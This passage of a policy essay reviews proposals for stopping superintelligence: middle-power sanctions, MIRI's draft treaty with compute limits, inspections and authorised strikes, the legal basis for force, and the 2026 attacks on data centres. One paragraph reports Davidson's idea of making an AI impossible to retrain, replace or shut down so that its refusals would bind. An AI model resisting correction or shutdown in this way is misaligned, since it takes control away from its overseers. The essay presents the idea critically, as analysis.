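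The plan's author conceded that the first version hadn't dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. The author's better answer was that members would need a deep belief in the dangers of ASI. It would be hard to tempt away leaders who thought that even the best outcome of an American victory was the end of their own state.

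### Whether any government would sign

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the paper for being honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks this shows that the attempt isn't feasible. He calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", in which any member could gain a great deal by defecting, and he considers it impossible to persuade such a varied group of countries to adopt it. Their governments are already short of money and anxious about their standing, and the plan would require them to use both money and standing on a global mission.

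Leicht points out that European officials have repeatedly delayed enforcing the AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds a rule burdensome to enlist the American government against it. If Europe hesitates to enforce rules in its own market, it seems unlikely to embargo the United States. He also thinks campaigning for such measures does harm, because Americans would take offence at foreigners trying to regulate their economy, which would make milder agreements harder to reach.

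But he accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He writes that using it would be "economically suicidal", but that they might feel they had no choice if the next few years went badly enough. If he is right, the plan's political prospects depend partly on how threatening AI appears.

There are some signs of growing concern among British and Canadian politicians. ControlAI (2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers in a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security, and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that politicians in London increasingly take this view. Canadian MPs and senators have backed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power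 coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026), some would like Canada to lead a coalition of middle powers.

This suggests that some politicians would listen, but it is far from support for the treaty. A Canadian MP can call for negotiations at little risk, while an embargo would endanger the country's trade with the United States, which buys most of its exports. Leicht and the plan's supporters also disagree about the national interest. The supporters think preventing ASI is the most important thing a small country can do for its security. Leicht replies that even if they are right, nobody has had much success persuading governments of this.

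### Other uses for the same leverage

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes that middle powers use their leverage to secure access to AI. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks this would leave other countries far behind by default. But the United States needs its allies to beat China, so he thinks they should help it and insist in return on buying the best AI on the same terms as American companies. They could also host data centres and invest in AI developers. If the United States still refused them access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea he admits is far outside mainstream politics.

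He also anticipates that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allies. To prevent this, allies could demand kill switches to destroy American data centres if they lost access. They could also insist that any superintelligence refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. For this refusal to be binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI. Davidson recognises that this would hand power to AI permanently, which might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard for anyone else to verify.

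Allies would be easier to persuade to join Davidson's plan than an embargo, since each would immediately get something valuable. But the plan would help one side win the race, and a threat to supply China would give the United States another reason to hurry. It also conflicts with the sanctions plan, because a country can't trade its chips for access to AI while withholding them to prevent ASI. Davidson wants middle powers to demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but he expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so by then they might have too little to insist on a pause.

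Another proposal would have France, Britain and other European states start a group that shares control of compute. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few closely monitored sites, develop AI there and give members access to it. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch the hardware off remotely, even if the rest wanted a project to continue. The founders would also warn outsiders that they might act against dangerous projects, beginning with market restrictions, but would leave the exact thresholds for acting ambiguous.

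A superpower would get more from joining this group than from joining the sanctions treaty, because it would receive a share of the AI as well as relief from pressure. But, as with Plan A, a government that expected to win the race might refuse to put its chips where others could disable them. Until it joined, the Europeans would rely on the same trade pressure as the sanctions coalition.

Leicht wants middle powers to become stronger before they try to influence anyone. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argued that these countries could compete and even lead in adopting AI. He has since told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that middle powers should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects the five American companies to spend in 2026. *A Blueprint for Multinational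 Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also favours a joint effort by several countries.

Leicht's larger project has some of the weaknesses he finds in the sanctions plan. According to guywj's summary in *The Future's Not Set*, its members would need political will that Western governments haven't shown since the Second World War, and would have to resist American pressure without defecting. Leicht was responding to American export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which suggest that middle powers can't take access for granted. If they built their own models, they would no longer have to depend on a patron, but they might become another competitor in the race.

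## Proposals to prevent superintelligence by force

A government facing sanctions or threats of sabotage can still choose to accept the harm and continue developing ASI. Forcible prevention means physically stopping that development by sabotage or military attack, which in Snyder's terms is defence rather than deterrence.

Deterrence requires no attack when it works, whereas forcible prevention works only if an attack stops the project, and the attacker has to stop it again if the developer rebuilds. But force doesn't depend on convincing the developer of anything, so it appeals to people who worry about actors that believe they can win the race. In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI describes a plausible future in which some powerful governments and companies believe so strongly in the "false promise of winning the race that they cannot be deterred". MIRI wants the countries that fear superintelligence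 to defeat these actors together, as Britain and the Soviet Union allied against Nazi Germany.

MIRI offers no evidence that such actors exist now, but adds in a footnote that the fear of them might be enough to make deterrence fail. The two approaches also overlap. A government that was certain someone would stop its project would have little reason to start, even if it was sure it would otherwise win. A coalition that could obviously stop any project might therefore rarely need to use force, and then mainly against those who doubted its ability or willingness to act.

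### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this far too little in his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold and lower the limit on computing power for training runs as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war if that would make large training runs less likely.

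Yudkowsky believes that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so on his view it would be the lesser disaster. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan would probably cause. In his article, Yudkowsky asks countries to be willing to run some risk of nuclear war, which is less than Vice's headline suggests, but he didn't say how much risk would be too much.

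Others accused him of calling for violence. He responded on Twitter that honest political writing should acknowledge that politics rests on force. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguishes the force behind a law from individual attacks, which he opposes. Lawful force, he writes, is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He has also withdrawn an off-the-cuff remark in which he imagined a treaty that committed the United States and China to using nuclear weapons. In a reply that a reader quotes in the essay's discussion, he apologises for the example and says that conventional weapons would be enough.

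*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put a moratorium into legal language, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that includes a draft treaty. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a revised draft that November, with commentary on each article.

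### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders to stop

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would race if it understood the danger. They write that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so the winner would die along with everyone else. Even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die.

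Tan's model supports this logic. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a safe AGI from 50 to 1 percent would raise the prize needed to justify deploying it from 2 to 100, and if the chance were zero, no prize would be big enough. The race to disaster that Tan describes requires players to think they have a reasonable chance of surviving if they win.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders will believe they can win the race. They write that some country might be reckless enough to try if its leader saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds badly wrong. But Scher and colleagues, who defend the same policy, report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. A leader who accepted that figure would be well informed by ordinary standards and might still race. A 10 percent risk may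 be a good reason for a ban, but the prediction that informed leaders won't want to race assumes a much higher risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on fear of a coalition to deter leaders who remain unconvinced. In their example, the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believe that their survival depends on nobody building ASI, and say clearly that they would defend themselves against any attempt. A leader who disagreed with them about AI "probably wouldn't want to try their luck against that coalition". The threat could deter such a leader without changing his mind about the technology, as long as he believed the six would carry it out.

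Prevention by force is a strong answer to a small country that misjudges the danger. It is less helpful if the unconvinced leader governs the United States or China, because the coalition then loses one of its two strongest members and has to confront it. MIRI's *The Coalition* describes a scenario in which one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other is doubtful enough to hesitate. A superpower that didn't hesitate would be much harder to stop.

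If a country keeps developing superintelligence despite efforts to stop it, Yudkowsky and Soares think member countries may have to use military force. They want governments to make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They would accept limited military action, or even a war if that country chose to escalate, because they can think of no better cause than saving the human race.

### What MIRI's draft would restrict

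Under Article III of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would govern through an Executive Council, which could later add members. The Council would act only by unanimous agreement. A technical body would do the daily work, and either superpower could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote, even on amendments.

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Article IV applies these rules:

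| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to improve a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limits below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

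Article V would give each member 120 days after the agreement took effect to ensure that every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s was at a declared site, open to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At realistic speeds, the 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Under Articles VI and VII, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site and check what the chips did there. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

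Limits on chips would gradually fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match what takes 10²⁴ today. Article VIII therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but it doesn't restrict research on uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

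In August 2025, it seemed to Scher and colleagues that continuing to run existing models couldn't do much to advance the creation of ASI. Their draft relies on this assumption, but coding agents have since made it doubtful. They warned that if it proved false, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. Rendall and colleagues question whether anyone could verify restrictions on ASI, and whether states would accept the monitoring this would take.

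### From suspicion to attack

A member that suspected another of cheating would begin by asking for an explanation. Under Article XI, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. Members could also use evidence from spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and they would offer whistleblowers asylum.

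Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits is aimed at building ASI. The coalition would therefore not have to prove the accused's motives, which it could never do conclusively. However, a company that trained a translation model slightly over the limits without authorisation would also be presumed to be trying to build something capable of destroying humanity.

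The Council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, making the violating country give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. An attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a state may skip the milder steps in an emergency. The attacker must publicly announce its targets and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation and not to retaliate.

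A country that left the agreement would still be open to attack if it worked towards ASI, as would countries that never joined. Article XV requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving and, during that year, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

The draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. An inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A Protective Action needs only one member with "credible evidence" of a violation. The Council reviews the attack afterwards but could condemn it only by consensus, so either superpower could also block a ruling against itself. The earlier version of Article XII in the book's supplement required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the members, but the November text dropped this.

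One reason to let members act alone is that a superpower could veto attacks on its own secret project if the Council had to approve every attack. MIRI also warns that a country might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race. Quick action by one member might prevent this, but only if the evidence was good.

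### Whether building superintelligence is an armed attack

Article XII of the draft claims a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". According to the draft, ASI anywhere would threaten everyone, and would arrive so fast that states might have to defend themselves before it arrived.

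A data centre doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country didn't amount to one. The treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose for middle powers tries to address this by having its members recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack". But countries can't widen Article 51 of the UN Charter by agreeing among themselves on what its words mean, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

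Many lawyers accept that a state may strike shortly before an attack arrives. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

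Most of the violations in MIRI's draft would clearly not justify force under this test. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the rules but, by the draft's own reasoning, is probably not yet dangerous. An attack on it would be preventive, although the draft calls such actions "pre-emptive". The claim is stronger for a project days from completing an intelligence recursion. Some lawyers would also relax Webster's standard. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that a state facing attack by an armed group should also consider how much harm the attack would do and whether there would be another chance to stop it. Both factors would favour acting early against ASI.

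Even on this looser view, someone must be planning an attack. A government that wanted ASI in order to disarm its rivals might meet that condition. A company that hoped to cure cancer and was about to lose control of its AI would not, because it would be causing an accident. The law has a separate plea of necessity for grave dangers that aren't attacks. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked foreign oil tanker outside its waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and nobody protested. But the crew had left the ship, and no country's territory was involved. Lawyers generally doubt that necessity can excuse an attack on another state.

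Consent could make some attacks lawful. A member of MIRI's agreement would have consented in advance to attacks under Article XII, although it is debatable whether that consent would still count if its government objected at the time. Non-members would not have consented. A reader who commented on a repost of Yudkowsky's *Time* article knew of no treaty that permits force against a country outside it, unless that country attacks first. The reader added that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned, was unlawful and therefore not a precedent.

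The UN Security Council offers the most secure legal route to using force. It can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", even if no armed attack has happened or is imminent. Authorisation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a smaller country's project, they would have a good chance of getting it. The route is closed if the violator is one of the five veto holders or a close ally of one.

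Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union refused. MIRI's draft avoids the veto by letting each member act on its own judgement. A coalition of middle powers could expect both superpowers to veto any resolution against them, so its only legal argument for using force would be a weak claim of self-defence.

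An illegal attack can still be right, and few people would want a government to obey the UN Charter if doing so meant human extinction. The weak legal case matters mostly because the coalition needs other countries to accept its attacks as enforcement, and they may see them as acts of war.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Readers of Yudkowsky's article argued about what level of risk would justify his plan. One reader thought almost everyone would call it "deranged" if the chance of disaster was 1 percent but support it if the chance was above 50 percent. Another replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million.

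Whether an attack on a superintelligence project is worthwhile depends on how likely the project is to cause a catastrophe, how likely the attack is to prevent it, and how much harm the attack might do. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe that a project would otherwise cause, and a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people. The attack's expected death toll is 100 million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the attack saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, when the project's chance of causing the catastrophe is above 2.5 percent. If the attack has only a 10 percent chance of preventing it, perhaps because someone else would soon build the same thing, the project's chance of causing it has to be above 12.5 percent.

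The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a ban is much smaller for people who count future generations, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing, and larger for people who expect great benefits from AI. One reader pointed out that people who think only advanced AI can cure ageing would blame a 30-year ban for 1.9 to 3.8 billion deaths. On that view, a ban would have to remove a 24 to 48 percent risk that AI kills everyone now alive to offset those deaths. The estimate is extreme because it assumes that without a ban AI would end death from ageing almost at once.

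Whether to delay an attack depends partly on how much the delay reduces its chance of working. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and an attack now has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, with the same risk of nuclear war as before. Attacking now saves an expected 300 million lives on balance. Waiting six months might reveal whether the project is dangerous, so that the government attacks only if it has to. If the delay reduces the attack's chance of working to 40 percent, waiting saves 310 million, slightly more than attacking now. If the chance falls to 30 percent, waiting saves only 230 million. Requiring a threat to be imminent before attacking makes sense when waiting does little harm, as is often the case with armies massing on a border, but it makes less sense if the project is quickly becoming impossible to stop.

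Many people reject this kind of calculation because it would let a government kill engineers and their neighbours based on a guess. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first only if its enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. An actor convinced it can win the race might meet the last two conditions, but it may not intend any harm and may sincerely expect its ASI to benefit the people it is endangering.

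A developer with good intentions can still endanger others. Most people would think it permissible to stop a driver who is speeding towards a crowd they can see, even if he sincerely believes that the road is empty. But with ASI, developers and the people trying to stop them disagree about whether the danger exists, and so far neither side can prove its view to the other.

### Who decides, and who might be wrong

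Those who use force to stop superintelligence could themselves be mistaken. They may misidentify their target and bomb a data centre used for weather forecasting. They may also identify it correctly but be wrong that superintelligence is dangerous, in which case they will have killed people and risked a war to stop something safe. Jervis's research on overconfidence applies to them as much as to those racing to build superintelligence.

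Requiring more countries to agree before an attack makes mistaken attacks less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a dangerous project will be missed. Suppose five countries each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them may attack, as MIRI's draft allows, the chance of an unnecessary attack is 41 percent. If at least three must agree, it is less than 1 percent. But if each country has a 70 percent chance of recognising a project that really is dangerous, at least one will do so almost every time, while at least three will do so only 84 percent of the time.

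If extinction is at stake, missing one dangerous project in six would be intolerable, which favours letting members act alone. But when real bids for ASI are rare, most alarms could easily be false, and the same rule would then produce many needless attacks. In practice, countries that share intelligence would also tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring three to agree would prevent fewer mistakes than these figures suggest.

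Most of the people at risk from an attack would have no say in it. If it led to nuclear war, it would kill people in countries that had joined neither side. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that building ASI also puts people at risk without their say, and that AI companies haven't asked anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it. The statement is evidence that many people want a ban, but not that they would go to war over one.

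### The danger of abuse

A rule that lets states attack data centres to prevent superintelligence could give them a pretext for attacks they want to make for other reasons. China, for example, might claim that Taiwan's chip factories were supplying a secret superintelligence project. The United States might use the same rule to destroy a commercial rival's hardware. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The next year, an expert panel set up by the UN Secretary-General argued that states with good evidence for a preventive attack should take that evidence to the Security Council. The panel rejected unilateral preventive attacks on the ground that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

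Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack when they feel threatened enough, and no agreement can stop them. Scher and colleagues think written rules make abuse easier to recognise. A state that had publicly promised to stop once inspectors confirmed the chips were gone would find it harder to justify staying as an occupier. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, because states that understood the danger might otherwise attack one another's projects without any rules.

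Yudkowsky similarly defends lawful force on the grounds that a country that knows exactly what will bring an attack can avoid it. But one reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objects that governments aren't necessarily predictable, since many make exceptions to their own rules. The draft is open to this objection because, although its training limits are precise, it leaves "credible evidence" undefined and lets the attacker judge it. In an emergency, the technical body can also change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, so a country could come under suspicion for something that was legal the week before.

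The reply about written rules is persuasive for most members, which would risk condemnation for breaking the rules. It is much less persuasive for the United States and China, which can block any ruling against themselves and are also the members most able to carry out an attack. Requiring a few uninvolved countries to confirm the evidence would make abuse harder but the process somewhat slower.

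Scher and colleagues mention another option that would make bombing unnecessary in many cases. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. A shutdown would kill nobody, and both governments would have agreed to the arrangement beforehand. Either could still misuse its switch, but the other would lose only computers and could respond in kind. Kill switches wouldn't help against a country that had refused to join and built its data centres in secret, so the coalition would still have to decide whether to attack it.

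## Whether force would work and what it would risk

To stop a superintelligence project by force, an attacker has to destroy something the developer can't quickly replace, without starting a war worse than the danger it hoped to prevent. Frontier developers rely on large, conspicuous sites, so doing serious damage looks feasible, but keeping the project stopped afterwards would be much harder.

### Why frontier AI is exposed today

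*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines. The largest in March 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset, and China had 15 percent. Sites have grown since then, and in November 2025 the research group Epoch AI expected several American data centres to pass 1,000 megawatts during 2026.

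A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, because satellites can see its heavy power lines or power station and its large cooling systems. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that "the cloud" runs on physical data centres that drones can hit. Most of the advanced chips inside come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a developer that lost its chips would have to compete with TSMC's other customers for replacements.

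Mazarr stresses the opposite difficulty, that each superpower has hundreds of AI-related targets. Both descriptions can be true, because one training run may occupy a single site while the country's AI industry has many others where the work could continue. A few strikes might ruin the most advanced run, but ending the programme would take a long campaign.

The developer would also start replacing what it had lost, so an attack that leaves the chip factories running can't stop a rich developer for long. If its stock of chips doubles every year, the chips due to arrive over the next 12 months equal everything it has now, so it could lose its entire stock and replace it within a year. If it lost half, it would need about seven months. It would also need buildings and power, which might take longer, and its competitors would have moved ahead in the meantime.

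### What would reduce that exposure

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work, partly because a developer could move its training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. The United Arab Emirates has been considering underground data centres since Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines when states might go to war over AGI. In a later version, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), they recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" for the United States, so that no attacker could end AGI development by hitting a few of them.

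Protecting projects this way would slow them down, because chips in different cities exchange data more slowly than chips in one building, and digging takes time. Delaney notes that China might catch up while the United States was protecting its projects. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM argues that states could choose to keep their computing power centralised because they would prefer the stability of being vulnerable to each other. An actor convinced it can win the race wouldn't share that preference, since its vulnerability is what stops it from winning.

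A model is harder to destroy than the building that houses it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that someone could smuggle out a single copy, and that monitoring is very difficult because the work happens in commercial clouds. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

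The MAIM defender counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the leader's advantage. Theft might therefore reassure a government that fears falling behind and make it less likely to attack. It would not reassure a government that fears loss of control, which would then have two projects to worry about.

A stolen or backed-up model still needs hardware to run. An intelligence recursion would involve running thousands of AI researchers at once, so destroying chips could slow it even if every copy of the model survived. Destroying chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer that lost two-thirds of its hardware could match its old performance within a year. One that lost 90 percent would need about two years. Better algorithms would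 also make it easier to work at a small, hidden site. A government that expects force to become less effective may be tempted to use it early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq never replaced the reactor. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme had to take a slower technical route and was badly run, yet a decade later Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

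The attack therefore delayed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a stronger motive to find another. Defenders of the attack can reply that Saddam Hussein would probably have wanted a bomb anyway and might have got one sooner with the reactor. The UN Security Council condemned Israel but imposed no sanctions, and the United States briefly held back deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010 without killing anyone. Obama administration officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 *New York Times* report by David Sanger. Sceptics pointed out that Iran had replaced the broken machines and that its output had recovered. Iran also built up its own cyber forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on dozens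 of financial institutions between 2011 and 2013. Many people saw those attacks as retaliation.

The diplomatic reaction to Stuxnet was muted, partly because neither the United States nor Israel admitted responsibility. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack.

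In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States then bombed three sites. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was closer to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. International inspectors couldn't determine where all of it was after the strikes.

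Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Russia and China condemned the American strikes, but the Security Council did not adopt a resolution against the strikes. Instead, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran that September. Whatever the strikes did to Iran's programme, Iran was at war with the United States and Israel again by March 2026, less than nine months later.

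Force has sometimes worked better. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria didn't retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt it. Israel didn't acknowledge the strike for over ten years, hoping that Syria's leader would feel less pressure to respond. A saboteur of AI could keep quiet too, but MAIM's lower steps depend on the developer recognising an attack as a warning, and MIRI's draft agreement requires attackers to announce what they are doing.

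Syria also had only one reactor and relied on foreign help to build it. An American or Chinese AI developer would have far more money, its own engineers, and copies of its latest model.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On March 1, 2026, early in the new war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

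*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by September Amazon had concluded it couldn't recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. The war may have slowed repairs. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that satellite images from July supported Iran's claim of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain.

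Iran put several of Amazon's buildings out of action for at least six months, but most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon has also committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. A frontier training run would be harder to move than a bank's records, because it needs many linked chips at once and few sites have them to spare.

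Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres that autumn. Russia said it had struck four in Ukraine to disrupt communications, military logistics and control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Ukraine then used drones to hit sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet search company. Fire Point, which made the drones, said they had disabled several modules at Yandex's biggest data centre, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

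Two days later, the third strike on Yandex in four days completely halted another of its data centres, in the city of Vladimir. Nobody was hurt, but people in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia couldn't order taxis or use banking services, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia’s tech infrastructure* (2026). In *Data Centers at War*, legal scholars Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) observe that where governments let companies build data centres in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later.

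The strikes also affected Russian AI. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that they derailed research, and Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) quotes one assessment of the damage in its title. That assessment was made within weeks of the attacks, too soon to know how long the effect would last. Russia was also already a weak competitor. The design capacity of Yandex's biggest data centre was about a fifth of the power that xAI's largest machine needed in early 2025, so a few drones could do proportionately more harm there than in the United States or China.

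One of Delaney's doubts about MAIM is that attacking a rival's civilian AI projects lies far outside current norms. Governments now have recent examples of such attacks, but all of them took place in wars that had already begun, and none of the attackers was trying to prevent superintelligence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon because it supported the American military, and Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain.

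### When a state would risk war over AI

Burdette and Demelash consider war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. In the later version that Clark quotes, the pressure to attack depends on what kind of shift in power a government expects, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first to build AGI will stay ahead.

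Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more inclined to attack, so explaining the technology to them could make war more likely. Boasts about winning could do the same, because rivals who hear a president say that "whoever wins AI wins" take it to mean that losing would be permanent.

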